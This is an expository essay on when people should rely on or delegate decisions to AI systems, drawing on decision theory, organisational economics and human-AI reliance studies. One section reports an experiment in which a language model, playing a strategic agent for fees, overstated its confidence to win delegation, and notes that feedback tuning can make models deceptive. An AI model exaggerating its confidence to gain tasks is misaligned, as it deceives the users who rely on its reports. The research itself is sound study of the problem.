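where $x_t$ is 1 if the machine was right and 0 if it was wrong, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. In the winning version a person keeps two running estimates, a slow one with a rate of about 0.01 to 0.04 and a fast one with a rate of about 0.1 to 0.4. She reports the slow one unless the two drift far apart, which suggests that the machine has changed. After a failure, a rate of 0.03 moves an estimate of 0.80 to 0.78, and a rate of 0.35 moves it to 0.52. Individuals varied a great deal. In a condition where the adviser's reliability fell from 90% to 70% and later recovered, the best model for 47% of the classified students was one in which they learned nothing at all.

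The two findings may be compatible. Beta-Binomial updating is also a delta rule, but its learning rate shrinks as evidence accumulates, and equals $1/(n+1)$ when the operator's prior and observations together amount to $n$ cases. A person with a constant rate of 0.03 therefore learns too slowly until $n$ reaches about 32, and too quickly after that. Biswas and colleagues gave people ten trials per task, while the ship experiments ran for 120 to 160, so the same constant rate could look like under-reaction in their study and over-reaction in the ship experiments.

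A constant learning rate can also be the better policy when the machine may change. Suppose an agent has succeeded on 98 of 110 features, and an update then cuts its actual success rate to 0.50. If an engineer counts all her evidence equally, her estimate will typically stay above 0.70 for about 105 more features. With a constant learning rate of 0.1, it will drop below 0.70 after about seven. The drawback is that her estimate never settles. If the agent's success rate stays at 0.80, her estimate will vary around it with a standard deviation of about 9 points, and she will occasionally abandon a good agent because of chance failures. The right learning rate depends on how often machines of that kind change, and someone whose supplier announces each update can learn slowly between updates.

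### Confidence as evidence

Many AI systems give a confidence level with an answer. An operator can treat that level like any other evidence, by asking how much more likely the system is to give it when the answer is right than when the answer is wrong.

Reported confidence is *calibrated* if it matches the machine's success rate at every level, so that the machine is right on 90% of the cases where it reports 90%, for example. Calibration is convenient but neither necessary nor sufficient for deciding which tasks to delegate. If a machine reports 95% whenever its actual chance of success is 75%, and 60% whenever its chance is 30%, an operator who knows this can convert the reported figures into the actual chances. A machine that succeeds on 80% of all tasks and reports 80% for every one is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help her choose between tasks. Reports help with that choice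 only if they *discriminate* between cases the machine will get right and cases it will get wrong.

The operator also has to consider why the machine reports what it does. Arghal and colleagues modeled an agent whose interests depend on the user's decision, in what they call the Confidence Game. In each of two rounds, the agent receives a task that is easy or hard for it. Only the agent knows which, and it reports high or low confidence. The user either delegates, paying the agent a fee even if it fails, or does the task herself, which always works but takes more effort. She sees how the agent performs only if she delegates.

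The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or strategic, or whether it is able or less able. An honest agent always reports truthfully, while a strategic one reports whatever earns it the most over both rounds. Most tasks are easy for an able agent. The user updates her beliefs about both traits after each report and each result.

An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone. Honest reporting by the strategic agent is not part of one. Suppose the user expects every agent to report truthfully. She then takes high confidence to mean an easy task. If an agent reports high confidence and fails, she blames bad luck, since easy tasks sometimes fail too, and her opinion of the agent's honesty doesn't change. A strategic agent with a hard task can therefore report high confidence and collect the fee without harming its reputation. Since it would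 do so, she is wrong to expect every agent to be truthful.

How much a strategic agent exaggerates in equilibrium depends on its reputation. If the user trusts it enough to forgive a failure, it always reports high confidence. If one failure would lose it the next fee, and that fee matters enough, it exaggerates on only some of the hard tasks. Such an agent benefits from reporting low confidence because the user then does the task herself and never sees the agent fail. Strategic agents may even report low confidence on some easy tasks, but only when the user thinks honest agents are a minority.

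Arghal and colleagues then used a language model, gpt-oss-120b, as the agent. They set its chance of success at 0.85 on easy tasks and 0.15 on hard ones, and set the user's threshold for delegating at 0.60. The prompt included the model's true chance of success on each task, so a false report couldn't result from missing information. Over about 4,000 reports, covering 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and the weight on the first round, the model reported high confidence on 98% of easy tasks and 56% of hard ones.

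These reports are much weaker evidence than they appear. High confidence was only 1.76 times as common on easy tasks as on hard ones. If half of an agent's tasks are easy, a report of high confidence raises the chance that the task is easy from 50% to 64%, and the chance that the agent succeeds to just under 60%. In that case, the user should do the task herself whatever the agent reports.

The 56% figure does not measure how dishonest language models are in ordinary use, because the prompt told the model that it was a strategic agent, that such an agent's reports need not be true, and that it should maximise its own payoff. The rate also varied with the wording, from 56% to 86% across five versions of the prompt. But nothing in the prompt recommended lying, and Arghal and colleagues point out that an agent could come to pursue revenue or engagement even if nobody designed it to. They note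 that tuning models on human feedback, a standard practice, can make them manipulative and deceptive.

The distortion also appeared when the model had to judge its own chances. Arghal and colleagues gave it multiple-choice mathematics questions, once with a plain request for an answer and a confidence figure, and once as part of the game:

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 82% | 86% |
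| Answers correct | 73% | 67% |
| Extra confidence when right rather than wrong | 29 points | 14 points |
| Answers correct at confidence of 90% or more | 87% | 74% |

The third row matters most to a user. She could correct for general overconfidence by subtracting a few points from the reported confidence, but here it also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

To estimate how much a user loses to this exaggeration, Arghal and colleagues combined the measured reports from the version without real questions with a calculation of what the user would earn. A user who takes the reports at face value loses 68% of what she would have gained by delegating to an honest agent. Because 71% of this loss comes from information that the reports no longer contain, a user who knows exactly how the agent exaggerates still loses about 48% of the gains. The calculation covers two rounds,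 but the experiment measured only the first. About two thirds of the loss comes from the second round, where Arghal and colleagues assumed that a strategic agent always reports high confidence.

Scepticism is therefore of limited help to a user, and changing the agent's incentives might help more. Paying the agent only for successes would not be enough, because a 15% chance of a fee is still better than no fee, so it has to lose something when it fails. With the experiment's fee of 0.10, a penalty of more than about 0.12 per failure would make bluffing on a hard task unprofitable in a single round, while easy tasks would still be worth taking.

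A user who can't set such terms can count successes separately for each level of confidence the machine reports, and update each count as she would any other record. The counts have to come from the conditions in which she will use the machine, because in the mathematics test, high-confidence answers were correct 87% of the time under one set of incentives and 74% under the other. If her threshold were 80%, a supplier's record from plain questioning would lead her to delegate questions she should have answered herself.

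## When is it rational to hand decisions to a machine with other beliefs or aims?

An engineer who asks a coding agent to build a feature can say what would count as success. Someone who lets a program manage her investments or restock her inventory delegates a stream of choices, most of which she will never look at. The program uses its own estimates and ranking of outcomes, so some choices that succeed by that ranking may be failures to her. She should still delegate when doing so has higher expected utility than deciding herself, calculated from her own aims and information.

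*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* gives a small example of this problem. A closed box holds −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. Alice, the operator, gets that amount if the box is opened and nothing if it stays shut. Opening it is worth (−5 + 3 + 8)/3 = 2 to her on average, so when she decides alone she always opens it. Bob, who plays the machine, first learns one of the two values that the box does not hold. Should Alice let him decide whether to open it?

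### Why free information never hurts an ideal reasoner

Suppose first that Bob wants exactly what Alice wants. He then makes these choices:

| Value Bob rules out | Average value of opening | His choice | Alice's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5.5 | Open | 5.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | Open | 1.5 |
| 8 | −1 | Leave shut | 0 |

The three rows are equally likely, so Alice can expect 2.33 if Bob decides, compared with 2.00 if she does. The whole gain comes from the last row, the only one in which Bob's information changes the choice.

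The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an ideal reasoner can never expect to lose by getting free information before she chooses. Let $P(e)$ be the probability that she will learn $e$, and let $V(a \mid e)$ be the expected value of act $a$ once she has learned it. Then

$$\sum_e P(e)\,\max_a V(a \mid e) \;\geq\; \max_a \sum_e P(e)\,V(a \mid e)$$

The left side is the value of learning $e$ before choosing, and the right side is the value of choosing now. Someone who waits can pick a different act for each possible $e$ instead of one act for all of them, and she can always fall back on the act she would have chosen without waiting. The two sides are equal only if one act is best whatever she learns.

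Good's argument had several forerunners. Frank Ramsey proved a similar result in an unpublished note, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931, and L. J. Savage proved the theorem independently in 1954 (Torsell, 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*).

The theorem applies to delegation because a machine that shares the operator's aims, and knows everything she knows and more, chooses as she would with its information. Handing it a decision is then never worse on average than deciding alone. This guarantee may not hold if she knows something the machine doesn't. For example, if Alice has heard a rattle from the box that only a −5 makes, she should keep it shut, whatever Bob has ruled out.

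Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, lists the proof's other assumptions. The information must cost nothing, and getting it must not change the situation. Skyrms's example of a violation is an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to make sure it is. The reasoner must also be certain that she will update her beliefs correctly and then choose the best act. Because these conditions can fail, *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the unqualified conclusion "clearly false".

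### Total trust

Few machines differ from their operators only in having more information. A machine may be better informed about most things, yet lack a few facts its operator has and be somewhat overconfident. If it shares her aims, how good must its beliefs be before she should let it make every decision?

An operator can rationally let a machine decide for her even if she wouldn't adopt its probabilities on learning them. Philosophers call the principle that she should adopt them *Reflection*, and it is too strict a requirement for delegation. Suppose a valve is either open or closed, and the operator thinks each equally likely. A program gives 90% to "open" when the valve is open and 80% to "closed" when it is closed. If she learns that the program gives 90% to "open", she should be certain that the valve is open, rather than 90% confident, because the program gives that figure only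 when it is. Yet she should let the program make any decision that depends on the valve, because its probabilities are always closer to the truth than her 50%.

Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, found the condition that fits exactly. They say that a person *totally trusts* an expert if, for every quantity $X$ and every number $t$,

$$E_\pi[\,X \mid E(X) \geq t\,] \;\geq\; t$$

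Here $E_\pi$ is the person's own expectation and $E(X)$ is the expert's estimate of $X$, whatever that turns out to be. The formula means that if all she learns is that the expert's estimate of $X$ is at least $t$, her own estimate becomes at least $t$ too. Dorst and colleagues proved that she totally trusts an expert if and only if, for every possible decision, she expects to do at least as well by letting the expert choose as by choosing herself.

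One half of the proof shows that if she lacks any trust in the program, there is some decision she should make herself rather than delegate. Suppose she would value a share at only $95 on learning that the program values it at $100 or more. She must choose between the share and a sum of cash just below $100, close enough that none of the program's possible estimates falls between that sum and $100. The program would take the share exactly when it values the share at $100 or more. In those cases she would rather have the cash, so she does better by taking the cash every time.

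The other half shows that total trust is enough. With two options, A and B, the program picks A when its estimate of A − B is at least zero. If she totally trusts it, learning this makes her own estimate at least zero, so she is content with A. The same reasoning applies when it picks B. Letting the program choose is therefore at least as good as always taking A or always taking B.

With more options the argument is longer, because a program may be unsure what its own estimates are and therefore what it will choose. Suppose she totally trusts the program but expects some option to do better than letting it choose. The program must expect this too in at least one of its possible belief states, since otherwise her trust would lead her not to expect it. Take the belief state in which the program's favourite option beats letting it choose by the widest expected margin, $m$, and call that option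 A. Any other state that gives A a margin of $m$ must also have A as its favourite, since otherwise its favourite would have a margin wider than $m$. So if she learns that the program expects A to do better by $m$, she knows that it will choose A. Letting it choose then gives the same result as A, so she expects a margin of zero while the program expects $m$, which contradicts total trust.

Total trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than one's own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. Dorst and colleagues proved this, and *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) gives a simpler proof. The equivalence requires that the estimates cover quantities as well as yes-or-no questions. In one of Dorst and colleagues' examples, a person gives three possibilities probabilities of 17%, 56% and 27%, and trusts an expert on every yes-or-no question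 about them. A gamble pays 29, −3 or −13 in the three cases. The person expects to lose 0.26, but the expert, whatever their exact opinions, expects to gain at least 0.3 and accepts. A machine with an excellent record on yes-or-no questions may therefore be a bad choice for setting prices or deciding how much to stake.

Operators will seldom trust a machine completely. If an inspector knows that a furnace ran too cold last night and her program lacks that information, she should judge at least one batch of welds herself. Dorst and colleagues accordingly distinguish global deference from local deference, which covers only certain questions. For example, one can let a forecaster make every decision that depends on tomorrow's weather without deferring to her on whether food has spoiled.

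### When the aims differ

Now suppose that Bob has a private stake in whether the box gets opened. If it does, he receives what Alice receives plus a fixed bonus, or minus a fixed cost. He still rules out one value first, but he now chooses what is best for him:

| Bob's private stake in opening | When he opens the box | Alice expects |
|---|---|---|
| A cost above 5.5 | Never | 0 |
| A cost between 1.5 and 5.5 | Only if he has ruled out −5 | 1.83 |
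| Between a cost of 1.5 and a bonus of 1 | Unless he has ruled out 8 | 2.33 |
| A bonus above 1 | Always | 2.00 |

In the original example, Bob's stake is either a bonus of 4 or a loss of 3, and Alice thinks these equally likely. Her expected payoff from delegating is 1.92, the average of 2.00 and 1.83, so she should decide for herself and take 2.00. Bob's information would raise her expected payoff by 0.33, but his different aims would lower it by 0.42. Misalignment harms the operator only when it is large enough to change a choice. If Bob's bonus were only 0.9, for example, his aims would still differ from Alice's, but he would make exactly the choices she wants.

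That tolerance disappears if Alice wants to hand Bob every decision she could face. Suppose Bob knows his own beliefs and aims. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* proves that Alice can then delegate every such decision to him if and only if, whatever his beliefs and aims turn out to be, he strictly prefers one act to another whenever she does after learning them. So if he considers one event more likely than another, she must by then consider it at least as likely as the other. She may disagree with him beforehand, because his beliefs may teach her something, but once she learns his beliefs and aims she must agree with him almost completely.

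The main step of the proof builds a decision around a single disagreement. Suppose that if Bob had a certain combination of beliefs and aims, Alice would prefer act A and he would prefer act B. Take a decision between A and B that matters only if Bob has that combination. If Bob decides, he chooses B in the only case that matters, so Alice does better by choosing A herself.

The proof assumes a range of acts wide enough to include such made-up decisions, most of which no operator will ever face. The theorem is therefore a good argument against giving a machine unlimited authority, but it doesn't count against letting it make one kind of decision. For a single kind of decision, Alice can compare the total value she expects from Bob's choices with the total she expects from her own, setting aside any reason to decide for herself regardless of the result.

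A second example in the paper shows how much misalignment Alice might accept. A box holds −400, 25, 100 or 225 dollars, each equally likely. Opening it loses $12.50 on average, so if Alice decides alone, she leaves it shut and gets nothing. Bob can again rule out one value. If he shared her aims, he would open the box only after ruling out the −400, and she could expect about $29. But Bob values money by its square root, for losses as well as gains, so losing $400 is only four times as bad to him as losing $25. He therefore also opens the box after ruling out the 25, even though opening it then loses Alice $25 on average. She can still expect about $23 if she lets him choose, compared with nothing if she decides alone.

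The paper concludes that Alice should delegate even if she pays Bob $50 to decide. Expected value gives the opposite answer, because the fee is more than twice what his choices earn her, and she loses about $27 on average. Even if she paid only when he opened the box, as the paper's tables assume, she would lose about $2. The paper reaches its conclusion with a special scoring rule, which it also uses for machines that face different problems from their operators.

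### Reach

A machine may also have options that the operator lacks. A trading program can act on thousands of prices a second, and an AI agent might enter automated negotiations that no person would have joined. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* uses the term *reach* for the range of decision problems an agent can get to and act on. Delegating may therefore change which decision problems come up, as well as the choices made in them.

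To isolate the effect, the paper gives Alice and Bob the same beliefs and the same aims. Alice can reach three boxes, and Bob can reach those and two more. Each of them faces one of their boxes at random and opens it if its average value is not negative:

| Box | Possible payoffs | Average value | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6, 3, 9 | 2 | Both |
| 2 | −8, −4, 12 | 0 | Both |
| 3 | −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | Both |
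| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | Bob |
| 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | Bob |

Alice and Bob both leave the third box shut. Alice's average is (2 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0.67 and Bob's is (2 + 0 + 0 + 2.5 + 5)/5 = 1.90. She should delegate even though he is no wiser, and she could pay him up to 1.23 per box and still come out ahead. If Bob's worst option were better than her best, she should delegate even if he were trying to minimize her payoff.

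Giving a machine more reach can also make its misalignment more harmful. Suppose Bob gets a private bonus of 4 for opening a box. If the original box is the only one, his bonus does Alice no harm, because he opens it every time, as she would. But he will open any box that loses her less than 4 on average, so if he gains access to boxes that lose her 3 on average, he will open all of them. An operator who has found a machine's aims harmless in a narrow job should therefore check them again before giving it new permissions.

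To compare two parties who face different problems, the paper scores each by its losses minus its gains, so a lower score is better. A loss is a bad gamble accepted or a good one rejected, and a gain is a good gamble accepted. This score doesn't always rank the options as expected utility does. Suppose Alice's offers are always worth 1 and she accepts them all. Her average gain is 1 and her average loss is 0, so her score is −1. The machine gets offers worth 4 and rejects half of them. Its average gain and average loss are both 2, so its score is 0. Alice has the better score, but she would earn 2 per offer by delegating and only 1 by deciding herself.

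The score is flawed because it counts a missed win as money lost. When both parties face the same offers, a perfect record is worth the same to each, so losses alone rank them correctly, and the paper uses only losses there. When the offers differ, a machine with better offers has more winnings to miss. The score gives the right answer for the five boxes but the wrong one for the $50 fee, where it counts every win Alice misses by leaving the box shut as a loss. An operator can avoid the problem by comparing average payoffs instead.

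### Keeping the decision and asking for information

So far Alice has had to choose between deciding alone and letting Bob decide. She could also ask him what he knows and then decide herself. If his answer is free and honest, Good's theorem implies that asking is never worse than delegating, because once she has his information she can do what he would have done.

Learning a machine's forecast and then deciding for oneself can be much better than letting the machine decide. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* describes an underconfident forecaster who gives rain a probability of 60% when it is certain to rain and 40% when it is certain not to. Someone with no information does well to let this forecaster decide whether to take bets on rain. But if a bet costs $0.90 and pays $1 if it rains, the forecaster will always refuse it, while a person who knows about the underconfidence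 can hear "60%", take the bet and make ten cents. Information also helps in the first box example, where Alice would earn 2.33 if Bob truthfully told her which value he had ruled out, whatever his own aims were.

Bob may not tell Alice the truth. Suppose opening the box costs him 3, and he says whatever suits him. He then wants the box opened only when he has ruled out the −5. When he has ruled out the 3, Alice would open the box if she knew, so he will claim to have ruled out the 8. If she understands his motives, she knows he makes this claim whether he has ruled out the 3 or the 8, so opening the box after hearing it is worth 0.25 to her on average. She will therefore open the box whatever he says and earn 2.00 on average, the same as if she had not asked him.

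Economists have studied when managers should delegate decisions to subordinates rather than ask them for information. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) showed that a manager does better to delegate to a better-informed subordinate than to ask for a report, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large compared with the manager's uncertainty. A manager who keeps control can correct for the subordinate's bias, but a subordinate who expects this will change the report, making it less informative.

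Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model of such reports in 1982. Suppose a shop's ideal order is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 crates. An ordering program can calculate the ideal, but its supplier built it to aim for 10 crates more. The manager's loss is the square of the gap between the order and the ideal. If she delegates, every order is 10 crates too large and her loss is 100.

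If she asks for the ideal figure, the program will add 10. She will expect this and subtract 10, so it will add more, and she can't believe any exact figure it gives. The most it can credibly tell her is whether the ideal is above or below 30. She then orders 65 crates or 15. When the ideal is exactly 30 the program wants 40, which is halfway between those two orders, so it has no reason to misreport in either direction. Her average loss is 308, three times as much as under delegation. Other amounts of bias give these losses:

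| Extra crates the program wants | Delegate | Ask, then decide | Decide without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 65 | 833 |
| 10 | 100 | 308 | 833 |
| 20 | 400 | 608 | 833 |
| 27 | 729 | 833 | 833 |
| 35 | 1,225 | 833 | 833 |

Delegating is best until the bias reaches about 29 crates. Beyond that she should decide for herself without asking the program, because its answers wouldn't be credible. Delegating with a limit works slightly better than full delegation. With a bias of 10 crates, forbidding orders above 90 crates reduces her loss from 100 to 87.

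Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. A strategic agent who faces a veto proposes what the principal will accept, so the proposals reveal less about what the agent knows.

These results depend on the agent adjusting its reports to the principal's response. If a program always overstates the number of crates needed by ten, however the manager uses its figure, it is biased but not strategic. She can subtract ten every time and lose nothing, so she should keep the decision. A veto over such a program can't hurt her either, if using it takes no money or effort. An operator therefore needs to know whether the machine's reports would change if she started to correct them. She can't assume they would stay the same, since a language model playing for a fee in Arghal and colleagues' experiment overstated its confidence.

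### Authority and effort

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gives a different reason to delegate. It distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over what happens. A manager who knows too little to judge her subordinate's proposals will approve them for fear of picking something worse, so the subordinate has the real authority. Similarly, a reviewer who approves AI-written code without reading it has formal authority, but the AI has real authority.

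In their model, the manager finds out which project is best for her with probability $x$, and the subordinate finds out which is best for him with probability $y$. Her best project is worth $B$ to her. His favourite is worth $\alpha B$ to her on average, where $\alpha$ is a number up to 1 that measures how far their interests agree. Whoever holds formal authority picks their own favourite if they know it, and otherwise accepts the other's proposal. Leaving out the cost of finding out, the manager can expect

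$$\text{keep: } xB + (1-x)\,y\,\alpha B \qquad\qquad \text{delegate: } y\,\alpha B + (1-y)\,xB$$

Keeping authority is worth $xy(1-\alpha)B$ more to her than giving it away. If nobody's effort changed, she would therefore never gain by giving it away, and she would lose only when both of them know their favourites and the favourites differ.

But effort does change, because a subordinate has less reason to investigate when his boss may overrule him. Suppose $B$ is 100, $\alpha$ is 0.8 and $x$ is 0.5. If the subordinate finds his favourite 60% of the time when his boss can overrule him and 90% of the time when she can't, she gets 74 by keeping authority and 77 by delegating. Aghion and Tirole also point out that an overloaded manager has less time to interfere, which encourages her subordinates to show more initiative.

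This reason for delegating mostly disappears when the subordinate is a machine. If a program searches equally hard whether or not someone can overrule it, it finds the option that best fits its aims 90% of the time either way. The manager then gets 86 by keeping authority and 77 by delegating. Saving her own time is still a good reason to delegate, because an operator who keeps authority has to learn enough to use it.

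Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement between keeping a decision and delegating it fully, in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the manager can reverse the action afterwards. Reversal has its own drawbacks, so she intervenes only when leaving the action alone would be worse. For machines, this works well when actions are easy to undo, such as writing a draft or making a tentative booking. In their model, the manager also has more reason to keep decisions she already understands well, and those where the subordinate's preferred option would be bad for her, for example because it harms other parts of the firm.

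### When the parties are not ideal reasoners

Most of these results assume that both parties maximise expected utility, and some need a particular version of that theory. In Newcomb's problem, a good predictor has put $1,000,000 in an opaque box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. A clear box holds $1,000. *Evidential decision theory* values an act by what you would expect if you learned that you had done it, so it recommends taking only the opaque box. Skyrms points out that if you follow this theory, you will presumably refuse a free look inside the opaque box. After looking, you would take both boxes whatever you saw, and that would be evidence that the opaque one was empty. People who give the worst outcomes extra weight, as Lara Buchak's theory allows, can also have reason to refuse free information.

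Real machines are less consistent than an ideal rational agent. A neural network may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or change its choice when someone rewords the question. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* concedes this but gives two reasons for assuming a rational agent. The assumption gives operators a benchmark, and if delegating everything is hard to justify even with a transparent and rational agent, it must be harder to justify with an opaque one. The benchmark is useful, but the second argument is weaker. A machine that follows a fixed rule, such as never deleting data without asking, isn't maximising anything, yet the rule may make it safer than a maximiser with slightly wrong aims that is free to use every option it has.

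Human operators also make mistakes, which weakens the case for asking instead of delegating. Suppose Bob shares Alice's aims and tells her truthfully which value he has ruled out, but she sometimes misunderstands him and leaves the box shut one time in five when she should open it. She will earn 1.87 on average, less than the 2.33 she would get by letting him decide or the 2.00 she would get by always opening the box without asking.

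## How is reliance scored from right and wrong answers?

Most studies score reliance by comparing people's answers with the machine's answers and with the correct ones, which experimenters know because they set the questions. To judge whether someone was right to rely on the machine, experimenters would also want to know what she believed, what she could have found out and how serious each error would be, but they seldom know all of this.

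In the usual experiment, the operator answers a question, sees the machine's answer, and then answers again. Psychologists call this a *judge-advisor system* and have long used it to study how people take advice from one another. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, used it with 200 people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Each participant judged 16 reviews. After first judging a review, she saw an AI system's verdict and could change her own. About half of the participants also saw which words had influenced the AI.

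The first answer shows roughly what the operator would have decided without the machine, but asking for it changes the situation. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that people may anchor on their first answer, and that in many real decisions nobody answers before the machine does. The experiment also removes a main reason for delegating, saving effort, because the operator has already done the work when the advice arrives. The results therefore show how people use a second opinion, which is only part of knowing whether they should hand over a task.

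When participants give no first answer, researchers can compare people who received advice with a separate group who did not, as *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does for some of its data. Suppose 40% of the unaided group judge a case correctly, against 70% of those who see correct advice. The advice raised the figure by 30 points out of a possible 60, so the acceptance rate is 50%. This rate describes the whole group and doesn't identify who changed their mind.

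### Three sets of labels

If every answer is either right or wrong, the first answer, the advice and the final answer can combine in eight ways. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, line up the labels that three schemes give them:

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
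|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not scored | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not scored | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
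| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not scored | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not scored | Beneficial reliance |

The traditional view scores reliance without considering the operator's first answer. If she ends up with the machine's wrong answer, she has over-relied, even if she would have given the same wrong answer alone.

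Schemmer and colleagues proposed the appropriateness view to correct this. They score only the four rows in which the operator's first answer differs from the machine's advice. When the two agree and she keeps her answer, we can't tell whose judgement she relied on. If she changes her answer even though the machine agreed with it, she is hardly relying on either.

Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) introduced the dominance view in *AI Shall Have No Dominion* to measure how far a technology sways people's decisions, for better or worse. Their term "beneficial over-reliance" means switching from a wrong answer to the machine's right one, which most people would call taking good advice.

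This view also labels the rows where operator and machine agree, which *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) scores by changes in confidence. A doctor gets credit if she becomes more confident when she and the AI are both right, or less confident when both are wrong. But she can't know which case she is in. If the AI is any good, its agreement is evidence that she is right, so a sensible doctor becomes more confident in both cases and loses credit whenever both are wrong.

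Researchers have not settled on one scheme. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experimental papers and found that ten used the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. Twenty of the 22 tested novices or crowd workers, people who do small online tasks for pay, and seven simulated the AI. Most of these scores therefore come from people with little experience of the task and little to lose from a mistake, so they are weak evidence of how a veteran weld inspector would behave. The review left out papers that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so these cruder measures are more common than its counts suggest.

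### What the simpler rates leave out

The *agreement rate* is the share of a person's final answers that match the machine's. Schoeffer and colleagues give an example in which an AI answers ten yes-or-no questions, seven of them correctly, and a person follows it on seven. If she follows the seven correct answers and overrides the three wrong ones, she gets all ten right. If she follows the three wrong answers and only four of the correct ones, she gets four right. Her agreement rate is 70% in both cases.

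Agreement with the machine also doesn't show that its advice had any effect. Campagner and colleagues report on 12 radiologists who read knee scans and seven orthopaedists who read spinal X-rays, both with AI advice. Final agreement with the AI was almost the same, at 71% and 72%, but the radiologists switched to the AI's answer in only 3% of decisions, compared with 19% for the orthopaedists. Most of the radiologists' final answers that matched the AI's were ones they had already given before seeing its advice.

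The *switch rate* avoids that problem by counting only initial disagreements and recording the share in which the operator moves to the machine's answer. It treats a switch from wrong to right and a switch from right to wrong as the same thing. For numerical answers, researchers use the *weight of advice*:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}|}{|\text{advice} - \text{first answer}|}$$

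If an inspector first estimates a crack's depth at 2 mm, the program estimates 6 mm, and she settles on 3 mm, the weight is 0.25. The weight is the same whether her first estimate or the program's was correct.

These rates leave out correctness, so none has an obviously right value. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on a normal acceptance rate, and lists several competing tests for excessive reliance. One is whether people accept the machine's answers more often than the machine is right. Another is whether they accept wrong answers more often than right ones. If a machine is right 85% of the time, someone who always accepts its answers relies on it too much by the first test but not by the second.

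### RAIR and RSR

Schemmer and colleagues use two scores, one for each kind of disagreement. *Relative AI reliance*, or RAIR, covers the cases in which the operator starts out wrong and the machine is right:

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{wrong first answers changed to follow right advice}}{\text{all wrong first answers that met right advice}}$$

*Relative self-reliance*, or RSR, covers those in which she starts out right and the machine is wrong:

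$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{right first answers kept despite wrong advice}}{\text{all right first answers that met wrong advice}}$$

RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 100%, and higher is better. A low RAIR means the person often rejects good advice, and a low RSR means they often follow bad advice.

Neither score means much without the other. Someone who follows the machine at random in 30% of disagreements will have a RAIR of about 30% and an RSR of about 70%, even though she knows nothing about which advice is good. *Beyond AI advice* treats advice-taking as signal detection. RAIR is the hit rate, the share of right advice accepted, and 100% minus RSR is the false-alarm rate, the share of wrong advice accepted. An operator can tell good advice from bad only to the extent that these two rates differ.

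In the hotel-review experiment they barely did:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (RAIR) | 30% | 39% |
| Wrong advice accepted (100% − RSR) | 28% | 31% |

The table shows that the group without explanations rejected right advice almost as often as wrong advice. This suggests that they weren't good at recognising wrong advice, although Schemmer and colleagues took their RSR of 72% as a sign that they were. Explanations seem to have helped a little. With them, people's final answers were 2.5 percentage points more accurate than their first ones, and without them 1.6 points less accurate. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which applies the same scores to language models, also divides the rate at which people follow right advice by the rate at which they follow wrong advice. A ratio of 1 means that people don't distinguish between the two. For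 the hotel reviews, the ratio is 1.05 without explanations and 1.27 with them.

When a machine is usually right, people can raise a combined score just by following it more. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But it found no sign that the explanations affected people differently when the AI was right and when it was wrong, and it warns against reading the gain as a better ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

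### One hundred welds

An inspector who used all her information perfectly would still fall short of 100% on these scores. Suppose that she and a program each judge 100 welds as cracked or sound, and that all errors are equally costly:

| | Welds |
|---|---|
| Both right | 65 |
| Both wrong | 5 |
| Only the program right | 20 |
| Only the inspector right | 10 |

The program is right on 85 welds and the inspector on 75. They disagree on 30. She can see whether a disputed weld is on a straight seam or an elbow, and this helps to show who is right:

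| Disputed welds | Program right | Inspector right |
|---|---|---|
| 18 on straight seams | 16 | 2 |
| 12 on elbows | 4 | 8 |

If she knows these figures and nothing else that separates the welds, her best policy is to follow the program on straight seams and keep her own answer on elbows. She then accepts right advice in 16 of 20 cases, for a RAIR of 80%, and resists wrong advice in 8 of 10, for an RSR of 80%. The four times she rejects right advice and the two times she accepts wrong advice count against her, though she had no way to tell which six welds those would be.

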